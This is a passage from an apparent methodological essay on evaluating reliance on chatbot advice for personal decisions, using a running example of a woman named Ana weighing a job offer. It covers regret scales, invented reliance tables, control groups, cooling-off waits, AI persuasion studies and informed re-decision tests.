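The record of the decision should include what the person did. *Tailored to you* (2026) asks users whether they would act on the advice the chatbot gave them that day, which measures intention. In the trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of participants who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice. This is closer to a record of what people did, but it is still self-reported. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people hand decisions to chatbots in real use, gives strict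 rules for classifying conversations. Under these rules, saying "I'm going to" does not count as an action, and discussing an action with the AI does not show that the AI caused it.

Studies also need to measure an adviser's influence separately from people's opinions of it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) therefore measures three things separately: what people think of the AI, whether they recognise its influence, and how their decisions change from before to after the conversation.

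Besides "followed" and "declined," the evaluator needs a category for people who do something that neither they nor the chatbot had proposed, as Ana would if she took the job but negotiated a later start. The evaluator also needs a category for people who have not decided yet, and should define both before seeing any verdicts.

### Asking for the verdict

The record should cover both whether Ana endorses her decision and whether she endorses having relied on the chatbot to make it, since the answers can differ. She might approve of the move but not the reliance, or she might think that the move was a mistake but that consulting the chatbot was sensible and she gave it too little information. *Who's in Charge?* makes this distinction by counting regret only when the person ties it to the AI's influence. A user who writes "I'm so stupid" may be regretting an old habit that had nothing to do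 with the chatbot.

The score uses the answer about the decision, as the standard's definition requires. The answer about reliance helps to explain the score. If an evaluator merged the two answers, a decision Ana approves of could be scored as over-reliance because she generally dislikes taking advice from software.

The word "again" makes the question "Would you make the same choice again?" ambiguous. After the firm's collapse, Ana would answer yes if she imagined deciding in March with only what she knew then, and no if she imagined deciding with what she knows now. The question may also lead people to imagine repeating an unpleasant experience. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 136 patients rated several statements about one throat procedure. On a scale where 100 is the most regret, the average score was about 15 for "I would make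 the same choice again" and about 7 for "I regret the choice that was made." Answers varied widely, so the difference is only suggestive.

A safer wording for Ana would be "Going by what you knew in March or could reasonably have found out, do you now think accepting the job was the right decision for you?" The answer options should be "yes", "no", "either option would have been right" and "unsure".

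Many researchers would instead use the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested on four groups of patients who had made different health decisions (*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, 2003). Respondents rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): the decision was right, they regret it, they would make the same choice again, the choice did them a lot of harm, and the decision was wise. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* describes the scoring. The researcher reverses the items on regret and harm, converts each item to a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25, and averages the five to get a score, where 0 means no regret.

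The arithmetic in any copy of the scale is worth checking, because the PhenX Toolkit's scoring note leaves out both the reversing and the averaging. Anyone who followed the note literally would give a person with no regrets a score of 200.

Brehaut and colleagues found that answers to the five items were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.81 and 0.92. Regret was lower among people who were more satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and higher among those who had felt more conflict about it (0.31 to 0.52). The study did not measure whether people give the same answers when asked twice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did, in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, and found acceptable agreement (0.71) among 704 patients.

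The scale is not internally consistent in every group. *Decision-Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports an alpha of only 0.40. *The burden of choice* adapts the scale to doctors' choice of subspecialty and reports an alpha of 0.87, so it can also work for career decisions. Evaluators who use it with chatbot users should recalculate alpha.

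The larger difficulty is that OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale* describes the scale as measuring "distress or remorse", not a verdict on the decision. The item on harm asks about the outcome. When van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues built separate questionnaires for regret about the process, the option and the outcome, they put the harm item with outcomes, and their statistical analysis supported the grouping. Their patients clearly distinguished between these kinds of regret. Six months after treatment, average agreement with "I regret the choice that was made" was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for "I regret the side effects I experienced".

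The scale's terms of use forbid any change except naming the decision, so an evaluator can't delete the harm item. It is probably best to ask the direct question first, give the full scale afterwards for comparison with other research, and report the harm item separately.

Turning the scale into "endorsed" and "not endorsed" would also require a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* says that no validated cut-off exists for clinically relevant regret, and counts any score of 6 or more as some regret. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* counts scores above 25 as important regret, while *The burden of choice* sets the threshold for moderate regret at 34. Someone who scores 30 could count as a success or a failure depending on the cut-off, a problem the direct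 question avoids.

It also separates answers that a neutral midpoint would combine. *Attitudes of patients with cutaneous melanoma toward prognostic testing* keeps neutral scores as their own category, which is better than forcing them to one side. But Ana may answer "unsure" because she is still thinking, or "either" because she has finished thinking and has no preference. The evaluator should report both groups and show how much the unsure answers could change the result. If 60 of 240 people were counted as non-endorsers but 20 of those were really unsure, the rate of non-endorsement would be between about 17% (40/240) and 25% (60/240).

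Even a careful question about regret can cause it, as happened with a breast cancer patient described in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022). One case does not show how common this is, but it is a reason to open with a neutral question about the decision and leave the word "regret" until later.

### The four cells

Suppose the chatbot's advice contradicts the initial leanings of 400 users, of whom 240 follow the advice and 160 decline it. After informed reflection, they give the following verdicts on their own decisions. The figures are invented, and nobody answers "unsure" or "either".

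| | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Declined the advice | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Total | 276 | 124 | 400 |

The 180 who followed the advice and later endorsed their decision relied on it appropriately, as did the 96 who declined it and later endorsed their decision. Of those who did not endorse their decision, the 60 who followed the advice over-relied on it and the 64 who declined it under-relied. The over-reliance rate is 60/240 = 25%, the under-reliance rate is 64/160 = 40%, and overall endorsement is 276/400 = 69%.

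These labels assume that a person who rejects one option would have endorsed the other, but Ana may reject both moving in March and staying for good, and wish she had asked for a later start. Everyone who answers "no" should also say what they should have done. Only those who name the option they turned down count as over-relying or under-relying.

If the assumption does hold, the table supports a second calculation, which reverses the first impression. The advice was right for 244 people: the 180 who were glad they followed it and the 64 who wish they had. It was wrong for the other 156. Of the 244 who should have followed it, 64 (26%) did not. Of the 156 who should have set it aside, 60 (38%) followed it. Under-reliance looks like the bigger problem when the evaluator divides by what people did, and over-reliance does when the evaluator divides by what they should have done. Both calculations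 are correct, so a percentage is of little use unless the report also gives its denominator.

Guo and colleagues' framework shows where the failures come from. These users followed contrary advice 60% of the time (240/400), and people who always knew which option they would endorse would have followed it 61% of the time (244/400), so the overall amount of reliance was almost perfect. If the same number had followed the advice, but only people it suited, 396 of the 400 would have endorsed their decisions, compared with the actual 276. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall *discrimination loss*, because it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Changing how much users trust the chatbot would do little to reduce it. They would need help judging whether the advice suits their own case.

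Guo and colleagues also criticise the usual definition for being all-or-nothing, and the four cells share that fault. A person who slightly prefers the other flat counts the same as one who thinks she should never have left her husband. An evaluator could separate such cases by recording how strongly people hold their verdicts and how much the decision matters to them.

### The unadvised control group

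People endorse most of their decisions anyway, so an endorsement rate of 69% is less impressive than it sounds. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies and found an average regret score of 16.5 out of 100. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, only 10.9% of 3,408 men reported regretting their surgery an average of 16.5 years later. But in the chronic pain survey, half of the 1,373 respondents had regret scores above 25. A chatbot that mostly answered questions about easy decisions could therefore score higher than a better one that took on hard cases.

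The remedy is to give some people no advice. In the invented example, 272 of 400 unadvised people (68%) endorse their choice, compared with 69% of those who received advice, so the advice apparently raised endorsement by only one percentage point. The Dutch prostate cancer trial shows why real studies need this kind of comparison. A year later, regret was low among the 163 men who had received a decision aid setting out the risks and benefits of each treatment, but overall it was no different among the 77 men who had received only the usual care. Without that second group, the low regret would have looked like a success for the aid.

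The control group has to match the advised group. This is difficult because all 400 users in the example were selected for receiving advice that contradicted their lean, and people who receive no advice can't be selected that way. An evaluator can solve this by having everyone describe their situation and state a lean, then having the AI produce a recommendation for each person before anyone sees it. The evaluator then randomly assigns some people to discuss their recommendation with the chatbot, and compares the people in each group whose recommendation contradicted their lean. Both groups should get the same facts and the same time to reflect, or the evaluator will also be measuring the effects of those.

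Followers endorse their decision more often than decliners do (75% versus 60%), but the difference may not be due to the advice, because people chose whether to follow it. The followers may have had weaker initial leans or easier decisions, and might have been happier with any choice.

The control group also provides a test of the assumption behind the four cells, which is that users' verdicts are fixed in advance. On that assumption, the initial lean was the right option for only 156 of the advised users, or 39%. Assignment was random, so the share should be about the same among the unadvised. Yet 272 of the unadvised endorse what they did, so if the assumption holds, about 116 or more of them must have dropped their lean without prompting from the chatbot. If hardly any of their recorded choices differ from their initial lean, the assumption is wrong, and people may be endorsing whatever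 they happened to do. The labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" would then mean little. An opposite-advice test, which steers randomly chosen groups towards opposite options, directly tests whether people endorse whatever they did.

The one-point gain also comes with a wide margin of error. With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.69 × 0.31/400 + 0.68 × 0.32/400) ≈ 0.033,

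or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −5.4 to +7.4 points, so the advice may have helped quite a few people, or harmed quite a few. Groups of this size can reliably detect a difference of about nine points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the evaluator would need roughly 34,000 people in each group.

Missing answers can also easily create a false difference of a point or two. In the Dutch trial, 86% of the men with the decision aid were still taking part a year after treatment, compared with 79% of the others. If people who dislike their decision are less likely to fill in a form about it, a gap like that could create or hide a one-point difference.

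## Comparing choices made at once with choices made after a wait

Ana accepted the job on the evening she talked to the chatbot. If she had waited a week, she might still have accepted it, or she might have found that her excitement came mostly from the conversation. In a *cooling-off comparison*, an evaluator looks for this kind of difference across many people by comparing the choices they make right after advice with the choices they make after a required wait.

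Waiting keeps Ana from deciding in haste and gives strong feelings time to pass, whether she is thrilled by the offer or still furious with her current manager. It also makes her less likely to be swayed by a fluent conversation. A chatbot can answer each of her doubts within seconds, so she may give in before she has worked out what was bothering her. If she waits until the following Thursday, she will probably have worked it out.

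But waiting cannot supply missing facts. If the chatbot gave Ana the wrong rents, she will still have the wrong rents in a week unless she checks them. Waiting also cannot undo a change in her values. If the conversation convinced her that ambition matters more than she used to think, she may believe it just as firmly a week later, and the evaluator still has to decide which version of her should judge. She may also spend the week thinking about something else. Her choice after a wait is therefore not good evidence of what she would endorse unless she had the facts to begin with and used the time to think about the decision.

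### Randomising both the advice and the wait

The design adds a wait to the comparison from the previous section, in which the AI writes a recommendation for everyone but only a randomly chosen group discusses it with the chatbot. In a second random draw, the evaluator assigns each person to choose either at once or after the wait. Because everyone has a recommendation, the evaluator can count how many people choose the recommended option even in the groups that never saw it.

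The evaluator has to fix the length of the wait beforehand. Otherwise, they could check the results after three days, a week and two weeks, and report whichever suits them. A week seems reasonable for a job offer with a ten-day deadline, but it would be far too long for choosing a restaurant.

The rules also have to state whether people may consult the AI while they wait. Allowing it brings the comparison closer to ordinary use, but any lasting influence could then come from repeated advice. Forbidding it is better for a first study because it isolates the influence of one conversation, and another group could be allowed to consult the AI. All participants should report any use of other chatbots. An AI that guides the reflection itself would need separate safeguards.

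Suppose the shares choosing the recommended option are as follows. The figures are again invented.

| | Choose at once | Choose after a week |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 62% | 50% |
| Without advice | 40% | 38% |
| Effect of the advice | 22 points | 12 points |

After the wait, the share fell by 12 points among people who received advice and by 2 points among people who received none. The effect of the advice therefore fell by 10 points, from 22 to 12. An evaluator who left out the unadvised groups would have attributed the whole 12-point drop to the advice losing its effect.

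The estimate is less precise than it looks, because it combines four percentages. With 400 people in each group, its standard error is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.62)/400] ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 19.6 points, so the advice may have hardly faded at all or may have lost most of its effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fade of 10 points, the evaluator would need about 750 people in each group.

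The advice may have misled some of those 10 people in every 100, who then recognised the mistake. Others may have forgotten good reasons for their first choice. The chatbot might have reminded Ana that she had already turned down two similar jobs and regretted it both times, and a week later she may mainly remember the cost of the removal van. Still others may return to the status quo without weighing anything, because staying put requires no action.

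An evaluator can test both explanations. To test for forgetting, they can give a random half of the people who waited after getting advice a short written reminder of the main reasons on each side, taken from their own conversation. If the advice's effect fades much less in that half, forgetting probably explains part of the loss. To test for drift, they can separate cases where the AI recommended a change from cases where it recommended staying put. Drift should weaken the effect of advice to change jobs but not of advice to stay.

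The remaining 12 points do not show that the advice was good either, since Ana may stick to the plan because she has told all her friends about it. To find out whether the wait improved decisions, the evaluator has to put all four groups through the same informed reflection and compare the percentage of people in each who endorse their choice. If 70% of advised people endorse their choice whether or not they waited, the wait changed what some of them did without making them more likely to endorse their choice.

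### How waiting changes choices

Even a short delay can change what people do. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, paired 168 students for the *ultimatum game*. One student proposes how to split €10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In half of the pairs, the responder answered immediately. In the rest, the responder saw the offer and spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before answering. Without the delay, responders accepted none of the €1 offers and 16% of the €2 offers. With it, they accepted 66% of the €1 offers and 75% of the €2 offers. The delay made no significant difference for higher offers.

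Each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers, so the exact percentages are imprecise. We also don't know which choice was better. A student who rejects €1 loses a euro, but may be right to reject it if the reason is principle rather than anger, and ten minutes of filling in a form may have weakened the student's commitment to the principle as well as the anger. Grimm and Mengel raise this problem themselves, asking what the immediate choice reflects if the delayed one reveals people's true preferences, given that nobody was hurrying them.

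A longer wait does not always have a bigger effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with the same game and a 24-hour wait. The wait significantly reduced rejections when people played for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, but rejections stayed frequent when they played for cash.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested how a wait affects people's choices about when to work. They recruited 122 online workers to count the zeros in large tables, which took about a minute per table. Workers could do up to 40 tables in a first hour or put some off to a second, but putting work off usually meant doing more in total. On the worst terms, putting off 40 tables meant doing 60 later. People who chose straight after reading the terms put all the work in the first hour in 46% of their choices, compared with 73% for people who had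 to wait an hour before choosing. There is some reason to call the delayed choices better in this case, since they usually meant less work in total.

Another group waited an hour *before* seeing the terms, and its members chose much as if they had not waited. Waiting changed people's choices only when they knew what they were choosing between. In a study of AI advice, the wait must therefore start after the conversation, and people who receive no advice must be able to see their options from the start of the wait.

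Imas and colleagues also had some workers choose immediately about work that would begin an hour later. This had only 40% of the effect of waiting before choosing. Ana's new job might not start for two months, but that delay would not necessarily mean she had thought carefully about a decision she made on the first evening.

The online workers might have used the hour to ask somebody for advice. In a laboratory version with 72 people, Imas and colleagues banned phones and conversation but let people read or watch videos. The wait still increased the number of tables people took on in the first hour by 14%, compared with 17% online. In their third experiment, 258 customers at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, received a coupon for flour. It was worth one bag on the first day they could use it and one more for each day they kept it, up to five. Of the customers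 who could redeem it immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait until the next day. However, the customers who could redeem it immediately were already in the shop, which might explain the difference, and Imas and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such explanations.

Evidence from laws covers more serious decisions but shows less about what people were thinking. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states that introduced a wait for handgun buyers, typically two to seven days, with other states between 1970 and 2014. The waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%. The estimate was the same for the 1990s alone, when a federal law forced 19 states to introduce a wait. The paper also found fewer gun suicides, but that result disappeared when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term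 trend.

These figures are good evidence that a few days' delay can prevent terrible acts, but weaker evidence that it does so because buyers reconsider. Luca and colleagues point out that a delay may also last until an attacker's opportunity to use the gun has passed, or deter someone whose reason for wanting one is temporary. In any case, a killer's own approval could not justify a homicide.

Divorce is closer to the questions people bring to a chatbot. Until March 2005, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could usually do so within a day of filing. Local courts then began to impose waits of one to three weeks, and a national law of 2008 extended them to one month, or three for couples with children. A preliminary paper, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), used the courts' different starting dates to estimate the effect of waiting. Divorces fell by about 4.7%, but the number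 of couples filing did not. The later published version, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern.

Lee considers three explanations. The first is that the wait simply made divorce more of a nuisance, in which case fewer couples should have filed. The others are that couples learned something new while they waited, or that they realised they had mistaken temporary unhappiness for a bad marriage. Lee favours the last explanation, partly because the effect appeared in summer and not in winter, and new information should not depend on the season. That argument is suggestive at best. A better clue comes from *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015), which put the fall at about 9%. Couples who had already lived apart, or who had conclusive grounds for divorce, did not respond to the wait, presumably because they had finished cooling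 off before they filed.

Neither paper shows that the couples who stayed together were glad they did. Both spouses had to agree to this kind of divorce, so the wait also gave a reluctant spouse more time to persuade the other to stay. Ana's mother, sister and boss all know she has a week to decide, so an evaluator should consider that they too have time to persuade her.

### Why a right to cancel is different

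A simpler arrangement might be to let Ana accept the job at once and give her a few days to withdraw. Consumer law often gives buyers a similar right, but surveys suggest that they rarely use it. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors. Of the 1,875 businesses called, 200 answered, and 155 of those gave customers written notice that they could cancel. Among those 155, 35% said that customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Sovern also describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission, in which nobody had used the right to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller.

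Most of those consumers may have been happy with what they bought. Others may have realised too late that they weren't, since about 82% of the buyers in 1981 received their goods after the three days had passed. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014) that people often don't realise they want to withdraw until after the deadline. He also told Marketplace (*Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, 2024) that sellers may offer better deals because customers can cancel, in which case the right could be useful even though hardly anyone uses it.

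Some people probably never read the notice. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. But ignorance does not fully explain why customers don't cancel. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers with a cooling-off period kept their original choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

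A cancellation right keeps the first choice in place unless the person acts, so an evaluator who relied on cancellations would probably overestimate how many people still agreed with their choice. At the end of the wait, the evaluator should contact everyone, describe the options neutrally and ask them to choose again. Accepting and declining should take equal effort, as far as the real decision allows.

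### How long an AI's influence lasts

The 12 points left after a week in the invented example are about 55% of the original effect. Real studies of AI persuasion have found both larger and smaller shares remaining. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

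The influence faded more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable. In an experiment comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later. But people who decline to give a second time may still think they were right to give the first time.

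A chatbot's influence can last for two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people moved towards the moral judgments that a chatbot was promoting. The average score rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. Scores for a comparison chatbot that promoted nothing also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two hardly changed (0.107 and 0.128). The study had only about 50 participants, and the gap at two weeks was barely statistically significant.

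These studies concern political beliefs, moral judgments and gifts to charity, not decisions about people's own lives. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. Ana knows far more about her own life than about most political issues, so a chatbot's influence on her might fade faster. It might instead last longer if she starts looking at flats the next morning. Participants in these studies also answer straight away and again later, whereas a cooling-off comparison postpones the choice itself. Giving a first answer may make people more likely to repeat it.

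People facing a big decision may also go back to the chatbot several times. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that research often measures attitudes immediately after a single conversation. It provides a dataset in which each person discusses one topic with one AI model over four weeks. The topics are climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about maths, but the method would suit career decisions quite well.

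### The costs of waiting

The most obvious drawback of a wait is that an opportunity may disappear. If the firm wants Ana's answer within two days, making her wait a week amounts to turning the job down for her. Expired offers can also make the effect of advice seem to fade even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose every recommendation in the example is to accept an offer, and one offer in five lapses during the week. Acceptances would fall from 62% to about 50% with advice and from 40% to 32% without it, so the effect of the advice would appear to shrink from 22 percentage points to about 18. The evaluator should therefore choose a wait that ends before the earliest deadline, and record what people wanted to do as well as what they could still do.

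Making people wait also imposes on them. Sovern found that more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing, but a rule that costs sellers little may still burden the person whose plans are on hold. Someone who has thought about a move for two years gains very little from another week, and may reasonably object to a researcher or a chatbot deciding that she has not thought enough. In a study, she can agree to the wait beforehand. A company that built a wait into its product would need a better justification. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) asks whether strict rules are less necessary when deliberation already changes what people do.

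Legislators sometimes make people wait for the sake of others. *Divorce law reform, family stability, and children's long-term outcomes* (Hertegård, 2024) examines the six-month wait that Sweden introduced in 1974 for divorcing parents with children under 16 at home. Families with greater exposure to the rule were 18.8% less likely to divorce, and their children were 1.8% more likely to finish upper secondary school. Hertegård describes a trade-off between the parents' freedom and the effects on their children. Those effects may justify the law, but they do not show that the parents would endorse staying married.

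Long waits can harm the people they are meant to protect. *Can't Wait Any Longer?* (Wong, 2021) found that older people became more likely to remarry when American states shortened their waiting periods for divorce to a year and a half or less. Wong suggests that a long wait may block one way for older women left poor by divorce to recover financially.

A required wait is dangerous when action is urgent. Nobody should spend a week reflecting on whether to see a doctor about chest pain or leave a violent partner. South Korean judges can shorten or waive the wait for divorce in cases of domestic violence and other emergencies. An evaluator should exclude urgent decisions before assigning anyone to a group. Participants should also be able to end their wait at any time without giving a reason. Those who do should still be counted in the waiting group, because leaving them out would remove many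 of the people who were surest of their choice.

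## Testing whether the choice survives more information

Waiting a week doesn't help Ana if the chatbot never mentioned Saturday work and she never finds out about it. In an *informed re-decision*, the evaluator gives her further facts, framings or opposing arguments and asks her to choose again. Nobody can tell her everything a fully informed person would know, so the evaluator has to pick material that could plausibly matter.

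The evaluator can start by giving Ana facts the conversation left out, such as the working hours or what her sister expects of the coming year. Ana should then read the strongest case for the option she rejected, preferably written by someone who would choose it. The evaluator can also present the same facts in a different way. If the chatbot described the move as a chance she might lose by hesitating, the evaluator could describe it as giving up a weekly evening with her mother.

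People who took a similar job, and people who turned one down, can tell her what an ordinary day is like. The evaluator should pick them at random from each group, because volunteers may have unusually happy or unhappy stories. Asking them what happened is better than asking whether they are glad, since most people endorse whichever choice they made.

### The stability test

Ludwig and colleagues suggest using this kind of material to check whether an algorithm brings people closer to their considered judgment. Suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot for career advice and then choose as usual. The evaluator shows a small random sample of them other suggestions and ways of framing the decision, then lets them choose again. If someone's choice stays the same, the evaluator treats it as D\*(X), that person's considered choice. If it changes, the first choice presumably wasn't the considered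 one. Because the sample is random, the share of people in it who keep their choice also estimates the share of other users who would have kept theirs after seeing the extra material.

Ludwig and colleagues call this method "imperfect" and would draw the conclusion only in some circumstances. One problem is that stubborn behaviour also looks stable. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner eats Doritos whenever they are in front of her, so the pantry buys larger and larger bags, although she wishes she ate fewer. She might eat just as many after reading any number of leaflets about salt, but that would not show that she wants to on reflection.

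An evaluator can partly guard against this by asking Ana beforehand what would change her mind. If she says she would refuse a job with weekend work, then learns that this one involves most Saturdays and still accepts without being able to say why, her unchanged choice is weak evidence. But she may be able to explain it, for example by saying that she had exaggerated how much she minds working Saturdays.

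Conversely, persuasive but misleading material can make a sound choice look like an error. An emotional letter from a man whose relocation ruined him might lead Ana to turn the job down, even if the cause was his gambling, not the move. The evaluator would then blame her first choice when the second was the mistake. Ludwig and colleagues make this problem worse by including persuasive tactics among the things a considered choice should withstand, since someone who gives in to a sales trick may simply be suggestible. The evaluator should check the material for accuracy, ask people why they changed their minds, and explain any deliberate tactic to them before they make a final choice.

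Someone also has to select the material. Ludwig and colleagues describe Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which a consultant helped workers decide how much to save for retirement. The consultant's software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, but the average worker who saw that figure gave up and did nothing. The consultant therefore capped the recommended increase at 5% unless a worker was willing to go higher. This was probably sensible, and the workers still decided for themselves, but the consultant had already adjusted the figure to suit their likely reaction.

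An evaluator who leaves out a discouraging fact does something similar. To guard against this, supporters of each option could supply half the material before anyone knows what the participants have chosen. A second AI could supply it instead, though it might share the first one's biases.

### What people do when they can revise

Most experiments on revising choices use gambles, because researchers can define an inconsistency between two gambles exactly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 participants, mainly undergraduates, six rules that economists associate with rational choice. One of them, transitivity, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Participants could have a later choice made according to a rule or make it themselves, and about 85% opted for the rule. They then chose among gambles that tend to produce inconsistent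 choices, according to earlier research. Participants who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

Afterwards, participants saw each rule they had adopted next to the choices they had made that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change neither. Across 468 such conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and dropped the rule 13% of the time. They left 37% of the conflicts as they were, and tiredness may be part of the reason. In another version, with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

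Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised once they saw them. To check that participants were not just obeying any rule they were shown, they also offered the reverse of each rule, such as one that picks C over A after someone has picked A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants adopted these. When those participants broke a reversed rule they had adopted, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%.

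The online follow-up is more worrying for anyone who wants to test chatbot users. Its 500 participants were tested mainly on one rule, independence, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others should not reverse someone's preference between them. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse just as often. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the sensible rule as to drop it (36% against 17%), while higher scorers were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck are cautious about explaining this, but one possibility is that participants deferred to the rule.

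The laboratory result also varies a good deal from rule to rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. One is transitivity, and the other requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when C is no longer available. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may fail to see how they have broken the more complicated rules. Ana might likewise keep her choice after reading the firm's accounts because she didn't understand them.

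The reversed rules are a reason to add two comparison groups to the stability test. The evaluator could randomly assign users to receive the real material, weak or irrelevant material of the same length, or nothing new, and then ask everyone to choose again. Suppose 24% of the first group change their choice, 15% of the second and 5% of the third. Then only 9 of the 24 percentage points reflect the quality of the real material. Without the other two groups, the evaluator might have concluded that nearly a quarter of users had been badly advised.

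In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball ran a similar experiment without asking people to adopt any rules. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several ways. For example, a student might see a gamble played in two stages, and later see the same gamble with the final odds already worked out. If the student chose differently, the researchers showed them both answers and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

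Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole exercise. They made their inconsistent answers consistent 46% of the time. When the researchers showed them pairs that were already consistent, the students changed their answers only 1.9% of the time, so simply being asked to reconsider had little effect. By the end of the second session, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. The rate did not fall on the rule about whether alternatives that are no longer available should affect a choice.

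The revisions shifted slightly towards riskier investments. Using a statistical model, Benjamin and colleagues attributed the shift mainly to fewer errors, with no clear change in how much risk people wanted to take. The students' final choices also matched across the two sessions more often than their initial choices did (72.2% against 68.1%). This small improvement suggests that they were getting closer to a settled view and not just tidying up their answers.

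When students explained why they had revised an answer, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake the first time. Another 38% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. It could also mean that the questions gave them new ones, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. This matters for Ana because the evaluator is trying to find out what she would have thought in March with better information.

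Both experiments let people revise in either direction or not at all. Even so, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes recent work as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Older studies tried to avoid this by giving people arguments on both sides, with mixed results. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants read arguments for and against independence in two problems. Participants rated the argument against independence as more convincing in both problems, yet in one of them most chose as independence requires. Two arguments of equal length may still put different amounts of pressure on the reader, and the difference is hard to measure.

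Evaluators can reduce that pressure by showing people a conflict between things they have said themselves. Ana told the chatbot, in one line, that she had promised to help her sister. The evaluator could show her that line alongside her decision to start in the new city at once and ask whether she still stands by both. She might change the decision, conclude that the promise was less binding than it sounds, or explain how she means to keep it from a distance.

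### Decision aids for patients

Medicine has by far the most evidence on giving people balanced information before a personal choice. A patient decision aid sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and often helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the research organisation Cochrane, covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The review compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing (Cochrane, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*).

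Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that patients who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and felt better informed. The options they chose also matched their values more clearly, and the aids did not make consultations much longer. However, 161 of the studies reported too little for the reviewers to judge whether participants and staff knew who had received an aid, which weakens the evidence on how informed patients felt more than the evidence on how they scored on a test of knowledge.

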